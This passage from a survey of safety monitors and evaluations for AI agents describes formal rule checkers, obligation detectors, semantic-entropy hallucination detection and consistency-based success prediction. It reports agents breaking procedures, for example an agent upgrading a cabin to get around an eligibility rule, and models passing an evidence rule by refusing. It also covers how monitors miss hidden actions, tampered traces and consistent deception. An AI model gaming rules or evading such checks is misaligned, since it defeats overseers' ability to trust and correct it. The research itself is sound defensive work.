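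In the main experiment, Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool requests in total, 6 of them unsafe. With no monitor, all 6 went through. Reelay alone let 2 through: a report to an unapproved address and a report whose "contains a secret" field was wrongly set to false. The program that reads reports, used alone, also let 2 through, both repairs without a valid approval. Together, the monitors stopped all 6 and blocked none of the 28 safe requests. Two monitors with narrow views can therefore each catch unsafe requests that the other misses, even when one view contains a false fact. But Ferrando designed the sequences to exercise these rules, and no language model chose the actions, so the result does not estimate how often the monitors would err on a working agent.

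### Rules from written documentation

The designer of an AgenticRV monitor has to write the rules and both maps by hand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, automate much of this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents to use. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as "validate the archive before deleting the source", but usually nothing enforces them. VIGIL works in three steps:

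1. It turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened output. Reading a file becomes the same kind of event whether the agent used a shell command, a dedicated tool or one field of a larger request.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the documentation into temporal rules, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run.
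3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks each rule against the events. If they contradict each other, it identifies the event responsible.

In one example, an agent processed video from a car's camera. It estimated how the camera had moved, used that estimate, M, to pick out moving objects, and validated only the final result. The rule required agents to validate intermediate results like M before using them. VIGIL uses a variable x to state that every event using x must come after an event that validated the same x. The agent had not validated M, so the run broke the rule. Without the variable, validating any other file first would have satisfied the rule, much as approval for one incident was accepted for another.

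The main test used 152 real agent runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without.

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent and AgentSpec check one proposed action at a time, so they could only enforce approximations of rules that span several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the language model judge shrank to 0.1 percentage points (F1 scores of 94.2 and 94.1 percent).

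When Li and colleagues removed the arguments of commands and scripts from the events, VIGIL caught only 46 violations and raised 13 false alarms. Many rules depend on which file a command touches, and without arguments all uses of a command count as the same.

One of the three misses involved a script called secure_archive.py, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the source file without checking the archive. Both actions happened inside the script, so the trace contained only the call that started it. One of the false alarms came from the translation step. The documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

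The recall of 95.8 percent probably overstates what VIGIL would achieve in practice, because the researchers discarded runs whose trace lacked the evidence to judge them. The figure measures how well VIGIL judges adequate records, but not how often records are adequate. The restricted vocabulary is another possible weakness. If an agent never validates anything, "validate" may not occur in the run. The formal definitions correctly count a rule requiring validation as broken in that case. But the language model is instructed to mark any rule it cannot express in the run's vocabulary as unsupported, so VIGIL might drop the rule because the agent ignored it.

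The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills and confirmed 34 of the 44 alerts it raised. In one case, an agent carried on after its version check failed, although documentation from the software company Databricks required agents to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The researchers did not report a miss rate. A check takes 4.4 seconds on average, nearly all of it for the translation.

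### Scoring compliance with a procedure

VIGIL gives each run a yes-or-no verdict. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, instead measure how closely an agent followed a procedure. One of their example rules is

G(search → F cite),

where F means "eventually". Every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Like the rule that a program must eventually close its files, this one stays open until the run ends. AgentLTL therefore blocks a call only if it definitely breaks a rule, and checks the remaining rules when the run is over. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

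C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task with artificial arithmetic tools. They derived each task's rules, including the order of calls, from a single reference run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94 percent of the time but passed only 15 percent of the checks on overall order, and its compliance score was 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.874, but answered correctly only 43 percent of the time.

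Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the order violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once where the reference run made them one after another. Whether this is a fault depends on the procedure's purpose. In a hospital, checking for dangerous drug interactions before recommending a treatment is part of doing the job correctly. If only the answer matters, a different order that leads to the same answer is surface variation, but the score still counts it as a functional change.

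The experiment also compared two ways of enforcing the rules. In one, AgentLTL blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This raised the compliance of five models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered that of the other two. The other, stricter way ends the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave three models their lowest scores because they could no longer correct themselves.

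The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on compliance, a quarter on correct answers and a quarter on similarity to the reference run. On the full set of tasks, its accuracy rose from 13 to 57 percent and its compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. On two kinds of task absent from its training, accuracy rose from 8 to 46 percent. The experiment doesn't separate the contributions of the three parts of the reward.

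An agent can also satisfy a rule by doing nothing. One rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When researchers told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the larger models' improvement on this rule came from refusals.

### Tool calls and their consequences

A trace of tool calls records what an agent asked for, which may differ from what happened. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; since rewritten with 2026 models) gives the example of a script called audit.py that secretly creates a forbidden directory, which a later cleanup step removes. The log contains only a call to an innocently named script, and the final state of the disk is clean. The paper's system, RAS-Eval, therefore checks temporal rules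 against both the tool calls and the state of the environment after each step.

The checker judged 800 attacked runs three times, each time with different parts of the record, so that the contribution of each source could be measured. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the checker found that the attack had succeeded.

| What the checker received | All attacks | Malicious code in a skill | Malicious code in a tool |
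|---|---|---|---|
| tool calls and every state | 93.8 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| tool calls and the final state | 73.9 | 20.0 | 96.5 |
| tool calls only | 47.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The agent did the same things in all three rows. Given only the tool calls, the checker missed about half of the successful attacks, including every attack through a tool's code.

The other two kinds of attack put malicious instructions in text that the agent reads, and their totals hardly changed. But flips in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. For instructions in a tool's output, removing the intermediate states lowered the measured success rate only from 90.0 to 89.5 percent, a net change of one run in 200, but flipped 17 verdicts. The checker no longer reported nine successful attacks, and it reported eight that it had not found with the full record.

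Ignoring parts of a trace can also make a checker more reliable. Fu and colleagues altered traces without changing the agent's actions, for example by adding a closing statement that the run had been safe or by deleting the agent's reasoning. In 25 percent of runs, at least one of four such changes flipped a language model judge's security verdict. The figure was 41 percent for a judge that could also explore the final environment. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, because it doesn't read the altered text.

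Recording the entire environment after every step would take too many resources, so RAS-Eval records only the facts that its rules mention and misses damage that the rules don't cover. Some relevant facts may also be in neither the calls nor the files. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the agents did not receive the information that determined whether an action was allowed, and each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. A monitor given the same information would be no better able to judge those cases. Inspecting a skill's code in advance does not solve this problem either, because a safe mail skill and one that leaks passwords can have identical code and differ only in their written instructions to the model (Li, Wang and colleagues, *PACE*, 2026).

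### Required actions that never happen

An action that an agent fails to take produces no event. A monitor can detect the omission only if it has a rule requiring the action and a record of the event that made it necessary. Suppose an agent decrypts a backup of customer data into a temporary file and must delete the file afterward. If the projection drops the event that records the file's creation, a run that leaves the data exposed looks the same to the monitor as one that never decrypted anything.

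Such omissions may be more common than forbidden actions. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined coding agents on SusVibes, a set of programming tasks with separate tests for function and security. Among the GLM-5.3 runs that passed the functional tests, 57 percent had a security failure in which the agent never took a required safety measure, and 30 percent had one in which it took a forbidden action. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. In one run, an agent using another model added a "remember me" option to a website and stopped once the functional tests passed. It had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

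The researchers then built a test from 240 real runs, half with unfulfilled obligations (339 in total) and half without. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49 percent of the obligations. None of the 14 gave a complete and correct list for more than 10 percent of the runs that had obligations. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, reported no obligations in any run. Across five of the models, average recall was 43 percent when at most four actions followed the event that created the earliest obligation, and 25 percent when more than sixteen did.

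Feng and colleagues trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 artificial examples. It found 58 percent of the obligations, and its list was complete and correct in 22 percent of the runs that had any obligations. In a separate experiment with 186 programming tasks, they ran the model when the agent first tried to finish and gave the agent the resulting list. The number of solutions that passed both the functional and the security tests rose from 12 to 28, while a general reminder to check for security problems raised it to 15.

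*MENTOR* (2026) intervenes at the same moment but uses explicit rules. An agent has to call "done" to end its run, and MENTOR blocks that call while a required step is missing. This turns "the agent must eventually delete the file" into a safety property, "the agent may not finish while the file exists", which a gate can enforce. The method fails if the run ends in a crash or if nobody wrote down the obligation. ObligationGuard can suggest obligations that no manual mentions, but it misses many.

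Scoring these lists requires another definition of sameness, because a guard model may write "delete the plaintext staging file" where the annotators wrote "remove the decrypted copy". Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol decide whether two descriptions referred to the same required action, given the task and the trace. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of a sample of 400 decisions. In 16 of the 20 decisions they rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol had treated two descriptions of the same action as different.

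## Grouping a language model's answers by meaning

To score their lists of obligations, Feng and colleagues needed a model to decide whether two descriptions named the same action. Monitors that check a language model's factual answers make the same kind of decision many times per question. A model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and a monitor usually has no list of correct answers to check against, but it can ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Because a model may phrase the same answer differently each time, the monitor groups the answers by meaning rather than wording. It then measures how spread out the answers are over the groups, which is called semantic entropy.

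*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in one run and G12D in the next, though only the random numbers used for sampling have changed.

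### Four answers and two meanings

Suppose that a monitor asks a model for the capital of France four times and receives "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Madrid". If group i contains a share pᵢ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is zero when all the answers are in one group, and highest when every answer has a group to itself. As strings, the four answers are all different, so each has a share of 1/4:

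H = −4 × (1/4) log₂ (1/4) = 2 bits.

Four different cities would also give 2 bits, so this version cannot distinguish a model that varies its wording from one that is guessing. Grouped by meaning, three answers are in one group and one is in another:

H = −(3/4) log₂ (3/4) − (1/4) log₂ (1/4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

This calculation counts answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do for models whose probabilities aren't available. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Merging the first two lowers the entropy from 1.36 to 0.47 bits. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detect errors about equally well.

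Merging groups of answers never raises the entropy. If the relation is too fine, it separates answers that mean the same thing, so a consistent model looks uncertain and causes false alarms. A relation that is too coarse causes misses, because it hides real disagreement by grouping answers that differ in meaning.

### Answers that entail each other

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything. To apply the rule, they used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies an ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked it against 300 pairs they had labeled by hand, and it was right for 92.7 percent of the pairs from one set of questions and 95.5 percent from another. Farquhar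 and colleagues instead prompted a general language model, GPT-3.5, to make the same judgment.

Mutual entailment can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers ended up in separate groups and the detector reported a confabulation. The answers did not conflict, and the person asking probably didn't need the day. The same split might be correct for a question about a contract deadline, where the day could matter.

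The usual form of the rule is far too coarse for computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that an NLI model put all of a language model's solutions into one group for over 80 percent of Python and SQL tasks. The resulting uncertainty scores barely predicted which code was correct. Grouping the programs by functional equivalence produced many more groups and much better predictions.

Longer texts need to be split up before their meanings can be compared, because one sampled biography may begin with the person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model break each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions, so the choice and order of facts in a biography no longer affected the measurement.

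Researchers usually compare such detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.8 and 1.5 bits, and three correct ones score 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that performs at chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a given threshold.

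Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, while entropy that ignored meaning had 0.691. But semantic entropy alone reached only 0.595 in the tests of *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines many signals.

Many later methods still group answers by meaning but change another step. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes one that turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each option. Others extend the approach to agents that use tools.

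### When the groups depend on the order

Both original papers form the groups with a greedy algorithm:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with one member of each existing group, for example the first.
3. If the two entail each other, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no answers are left.

If 20 answers all mean the same, comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group takes 19 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to check every pair. This shortcut relies on transitivity, meaning that an answer that matches one member of a group matches them all. Logical entailment is transitive, but a model's judgments about entailment may not be.

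The greedy algorithm can group the same answers differently depending on which comes first. For example, a judge that overlooks one missing detail but not two would match "October 1998" with both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but would not match those two with each other. If the algorithm starts with "October 1998", both other answers join its group and the entropy is zero, which indicates complete agreement. If it starts with either of the others, it forms two groups and the entropy is 0.92 bits, which indicates considerable uncertainty. The algorithm is still in use, for example in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026).

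One remedy is to compare all pairs of answers, link those that match, and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does this when measuring how varied a model's responses are, because it judges similarity by prompting a language model, and those judgments may not be transitive. *HEDGE* (2025) also does this, linking answers that entail each other. These groups, called "connected components", don't depend on the order in which answers are compared, so the three dates always form one group.

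The disadvantage is that a single mistaken link can merge two large groups. If five answers say Paris and five say Madrid, the judge should reject all 25 Paris-Madrid pairs. A judge that wrongly accepts 2 percent of such pairs, independently, has a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one. The entropy then falls from 1 bit to zero, and the monitor fails to detect that the answers were evenly split.

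Another remedy, kernel language entropy, uses graded similarity instead of groups. Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger connections between more similar answers. It then models how heat would spread through the network and computes an entropy from the result. Closely related answers add less uncertainty than unrelated ones, and similarity doesn't have to be transitive. But there are no groups for a person to inspect, and the designer has to choose extra settings, such as how long the heat spreads.

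Spectral methods use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network, its Laplacian. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), which looks for ambiguous questions, averages the entailment probabilities in the two directions for each pair of answers and then computes

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. If the answers form clean groups, with similarity 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, U is exactly the number of groups. For the three dates, with similarity 1 for each accepted pair and 0 for the rejected one, the eigenvalues are 0, 1/2 and 7/6, so U = 1 + 1/2 + 0 = 1.5. The method counts one and a half meanings, whatever the order.

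Spectral methods can also produce definite groups. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) assumes that the judge accepts a pair with one fixed probability if the texts mean the same and another if they do not. Spectral clustering looks for the groups that best explain the whole pattern of verdicts, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of texts grows. The proof assumes that the number of groups is known, although it can be estimated.

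Liu tested six judges on sentences that listed a man's hobbies in various orders. The estimates were generally accurate when p − q was above 0.4. GPT-3.5 did well, with p = 0.87 and q = 0.07. Ministral-3B accepted 99 percent of the matching pairs but also 77 percent of the others, and its estimates were poor. These tests used 30 to 70 texts, while semantic entropy typically uses about ten. The assumption that errors are random is also doubtful, since a judge that always separates a year from a full date makes the same error on every such pair, and more samples will not correct it.

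### Agreement with human groups

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues compared automatic groups with human ones in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). They used 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and collected 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini. A human annotator sorted the responses into groups. The table shows the share of response pairs for which each method agreed with the annotator on whether the two belonged in the same group.

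| Method | Annotator found several groups | Annotator found one group |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mutual entailment, prompted language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Distance between embeddings, best setting | 0.82 | 0.80 |

In the last column, every disagreement is a false split, because the annotator had grouped all the responses together. The NLI model separated 11 percent of these pairs and the language model 20 percent, so a monitor would have measured uncertainty where only the wording differed. The comparison relies on one annotator and mostly very short answers.

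*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a clustering accuracy of 94 percent on 100 ordinary factual questions. Most of the errors were again false splits, often between wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know".

The main subject of McCabe and colleagues' paper is an error in the opposite direction. Ten answers are often too few to include every meaning the model might produce, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small sample. One of their formulas estimates the total number of groups as

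kn / (n − f₁),

where n is the number of answers, k the number of groups found, and f₁ the number of groups with only one member. Ten answers in four groups, two of them with a single member, give 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5, which suggests that one meaning has not yet appeared. McCabe and colleagues combine this formula with the spectral count, and the result predicts wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy does. The correction depends on accurate grouping, though. If the judge wrongly separates one paraphrase from the rest, the formula treats it as a sign of further unseen meanings.

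### The comparison rule and the aggregation step

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have worked on the wrong part of the problem. They write all these methods as

U = F(S),

where S is a table that holds a similarity score for every pair of answers, and F turns the table into a single number. A comparison rule fills in the table. The aggregation step F may be the entropy of groups, a kernel entropy or a spectral formula. Most papers propose a new F and borrow the comparison rule from a model that someone trained for another purpose. According to Hoche and colleagues, the borrowed rule is the bottleneck.

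They tested three kinds of borrowed rule on pairs of answers for which they knew the right verdict. The last column gives the scores of a rule they trained themselves.

| Pair of answers | Right verdict | Borrowed rule | Its average score | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, key fact changed | different | general sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same ending, different fact earlier | different | answering model's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
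| Shortest and longest correct answer | same | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | same | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the first row, two answers might be identical except that one names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and the other names Alfred Wallace. A general encoder, an embedding model like the one in AsmRAG, gives the two a high similarity score because they share a topic and nearly all their words, so this measure of similarity is too coarse for checking facts.

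The third row has the opposite problem. "Charles Darwin" and a longer answer that adds the date of publication name the same author, but the short answer does not entail the date. The NLI model classifies the entailment correctly, and the mistake is using mutual entailment to decide whether two responses give the same answer to the question. A better NLI model would not fix this, because it would separate the two responses even more reliably.

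Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question together with one answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 questions ten times, and another model marked each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each training example combined two correct answers, a and b, with an incorrect answer w to the same question. The training minimizes

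max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, b) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity score. The penalty disappears once the two correct answers are at least 0.2 more similar than the correct and incorrect ones. If s(a, b) is 0.6 and s(a, w) is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the scores further apart. Nobody has to label pairs as having the same meaning, because all correct answers to a question are assumed to agree. Two incorrect answers never serve as a matching pair, since they may be wrong in different ways.

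The choice of incorrect answers strongly affects the results. With one of the spectral methods, training raised the encoder's average AUROC from 0.679 to 0.759. Training only on matching pairs gave 0.650, because the encoder learned to ignore differences without learning which ones matter. Adding answers to unrelated questions as the contrast gave 0.705, but the encoder could often tell those apart by topic alone. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the AUROC only from 0.759 to 0.742.

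The main experiment tested six models on three sets of questions each. Three of the models answered questions about images. The researchers replaced the comparison rule in existing methods but kept their aggregation step.

| Method | AUROC, borrowed rule | AUROC, trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | 0.612 | 0.724 |
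| Kernel language entropy, heat version | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spectral entropy of encoder similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best average thus rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Hoche and colleagues report an improvement in 120 of 126 settings, but that total includes a method that never compares answers and uses the encoder only to give more weight to important words. Without that method, the count is 105 of 108, which supports their argument even more strongly. The new rule is also about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

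In the table, the graded methods lead the methods that form groups by about 0.03, but most of this lead comes from the threshold at which two answers count as the same, rather than from the aggregation step. The researchers had fixed this threshold at 0.5 in advance. Raising it to 0.7, which makes the relation finer, increased the AUROC of the version that counts answers from 0.724 to 0.751, and the AUROC was still rising. The choice of relation therefore explains most of the differences between these methods.

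The entailment-based methods in the comparison all used an NLI model, and Hoche and colleagues did not test a current language model instructed to decide whether two answers agree on the fact in question. They also let the answering models write answers of any length, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had asked for one brief sentence. Free-length answers are especially hard to group by mutual entailment, which may help explain why ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.61 here and 0.79 in the earlier paper. The trained rule's average scores of 0.45 for a changed fact and 0.57 for a bare name are close to the 0.5 threshold, so the rule probably misjudges many such pairs.

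### Repeated false answers

Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers disagree. If a model asked to name a continent gives a different one each time, its entropy is high although every answer is correct. Consistently wrong answers are more dangerous. If a model wrongly answers "Madrid" ten times, all ten answers fall in one group and the entropy is zero, just as if it had correctly answered "Paris" ten times. The detector's score depends only on the group sizes, which are identical in both cases, so by Ferrando's condition no threshold or formula applied to those sizes can distinguish them.

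Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from what their method is meant to detect. A model may repeat a falsehood because its training data contained a common misconception, because it makes the same reasoning error each time, or because training rewarded it for misleading users. The last possibility matters most for safety monitoring, and a model that deceives consistently would look certain under this method.

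Better grouping makes a repeated false answer slightly harder to catch. A rule that is too fine may put different wordings of the same false answer in separate groups and so raise an alarm by accident. Hoche and colleagues' encoder prevents these accidental alarms. It gives two phrasings of "Madrid" a similarity of 0.980 and two phrasings of "Paris" 0.975. Both scores are right, because the encoder measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. To catch the repeated error, a monitor needs evidence from outside the model's answers, such as a reference work.

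## Comparing agent runs by their outcome

We can compare the answers to a repeated question because they are text. But when an AI agent repeats a task, the result is mostly a change in the world, such as a canceled booking, and the agent's closing message may describe that change wrongly. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether agreement between repeated runs predicts that an agent has succeeded, using several definitions of when two runs agree.

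### Five rules and a canceled booking

Four of the rules compare runs only by the type of each action, meaning which tool the agent used or whether it messaged the user. Each rule compares a reference run with each repeated run and averages the scores.

- **First action.** The score is 1 if both runs begin with the same type of action, and 0 otherwise.
- **Action set.** The score is the number of types that occur in both runs, divided by the number that occur in at least one.
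- **Action distribution.** This rule compares how large a share of the run each type makes up. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.
- **Edit distance.** The score is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of types into the other, and n is the length of the longer sequence.

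For the fifth rule, a language model reads both transcripts and judges whether the runs reached the same net outcome. The score is the share of repeated runs that the model judges to match.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. In run A, the agent looks up the booking (L), reads the policy (P), cancels (C) and refunds the fare (R). In run B, it reads the policy first and looks up the booking twice, giving P, L, L, C, R. In run C, it takes the same steps in the same order as in run A, but on the wrong booking.

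A and B both end in C, R, so the edit distance is the number of edits needed to turn L, P into P, L, L. This takes two edits, inserting a P at the front and replacing the original P with an L. The score is therefore 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

| Rule | Run B compared with A | Run C compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 1 |
| Action set | 1 | 1 |
| Action distribution | 0.98 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 0.6 | 1 |
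| Net outcome | same | different |

Under all four action-type rules, run C is at least as close to run A as run B is, although only B did what the customer wanted. The rules ignore the arguments of a call, so canceling one booking counts as the same action as canceling any other.

A perfect edit-distance score means that two runs have identical sequences. Identical sequences imply identical distributions, which imply identical sets, so these relations run from finer to coarser. "Same net outcome" is neither finer nor coarser than identical sequences, because it groups A with B even though their sequences differ, and separates A from C even though their sequences are identical.

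Comparing arguments as well would separate C from A but would not bring B closer. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of arguments with a method that compares the actions different runs take from the same state. Requiring the arguments to match raised the average AUROC for predicting success from 0.794 to 0.811. It helped in a simulated household, where "go to" made up 41 to 60 percent of the steps and only the destination distinguished one "go to" step from another. In an environment where the agents used 173 to 227 different functions, matching names alone worked slightly better, perhaps because strict matching also separated runs because of differences in minor settings.

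### How well agreement predicted success

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on four sets of simulated tasks. One set had 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a leaderboard for tool use. The other three came from τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer, and had 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. For each task they recorded one reference run at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness, and three runs with random sampling. They then measured how well agreement with the reference run predicted whether that run had succeeded.

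The outcome judge and the action-set rule most often ranked highest among the ways of measuring agreement. The airline results show how uncertain the rankings are. The last column gives the AUROC of a much simpler predictor, which treats fewer agent turns as a sign of success.

| Model | Best agreement rule, airline tasks | AUROC (95% interval) | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | net outcome | 0.65 (0.46–0.81) | 0.67 |
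| gpt-oss-20b | action set | 0.82 (0.69–0.93) | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | net outcome | 0.58 (0.38–0.76) | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | net outcome | 0.87 (0.73–0.98) | 0.70 |
| MiniMax-M3 | edit distance | 0.74 (0.59–0.88) | 0.78 |

The 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B was the highest score of any agreement rule in the study, but it is based on only 13 failed runs. The airline difference between the outcome judge and the best other agreement rule was not clearly distinguishable from zero for any of the five models. For three of them, counting turns gave a higher estimate than the best agreement rule.

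Results on the other tasks also varied. The action-set rule scored 0.85 for MiniMax-M3 on telecom, while the outcome judge scored 0.34 for GPT-4o mini, well below chance. The first-action rule stayed near chance on most τ²-bench tasks because nearly every run begins with a message to the customer. The action-type rules averaged 0.705 across all models and data sets, and the outcome judge averaged 0.686. This comparison favors the action-type rules because it uses the best of the four in each case.

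Agreement between runs is also a poor sign of success when an agent keeps failing in the same way. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95 percent of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 40 percent of pairs in which both failed, and 22 percent of pairs in which only one succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts on 31 of the 50 airline tasks, so agreement between its runs often reflected repeated failure.

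Results on other benchmarks are similar. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) counted distinct action sequences on factual questions and obtained AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78. When Ma and colleagues retested the action-set rule on three other benchmarks, it averaged 0.68 but scored exactly 0.50 in a simulated web shop. Runs there tend to follow the same steps of searching, clicking, selecting options and buying, even when the agent buys the wrong product.

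### How the benchmarks grade a run

The success that these rules try to predict is itself judged mostly by outcome. In *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task so that only one final database would be correct. A run succeeds if it produces that database and the agent's messages contain any required information. The agent may make extra read calls, since these don't change the database.

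τ²-bench combines several checks, depending on the domain:

- For retail tasks, it compares the final database with the correct one. On 40 of the 114 tasks, GPT-4.1 also judges whether the agent met requirements written in English.
- For airline tasks, it compares databases, and on 6 of the 50 tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required information.
- For telecom tasks, it tests the final state of the customer's simulated device and account. On 20 of the 114 tasks, the agent must also have made certain tool calls, in any order.

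BFCL-v4 checks the agent's run after each user turn. As *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes, it compares the visible state of the simulated services with their state after a reference solution. The results the agent received must also include the results of the reference calls, but the check does not penalize extra calls.

The outcome judge and the grade it predicts therefore ignore much the same differences. A high AUROC shows that the judge approximates this grade, but it is not evidence that outcomes are the right thing to compare. Bouchard and Chauhan also checked the judge against the retail and airline databases. Of the pairs it labeled equivalent, 88 percent were, and it identified 93 percent of the equivalent pairs. The check covered 1,365 pairs in which at least one run had left the database in the correct state. It excluded pairs in which both runs had failed,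 where the judge has to detect whether they failed in different ways.

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a run with a full score might still be a failure, since the agent could have returned an order without asking the customer to confirm. Later studies suggest that such cases are common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 review τ-bench runs by three models and found that 27 to 78 percent of the successful runs contained a violation, such as a broken rule or a false statement to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, although the agent was the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

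A case in *Soteria* (2026) closely resembles the booking example. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded a cabin to get around the eligibility rule and canceled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. It received full credit because the cancellations were the expected outcome of the task. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as dependent on the conversation or on an earlier read. The final database would not normally show whether the agent met them.

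The expected outcome can also be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks in the original τ-bench that conflict with the airline's policy, such as one involving a cancellation without a qualifying reason. An agent that correctly refuses such a request may fail the task.

### When reading is the violation

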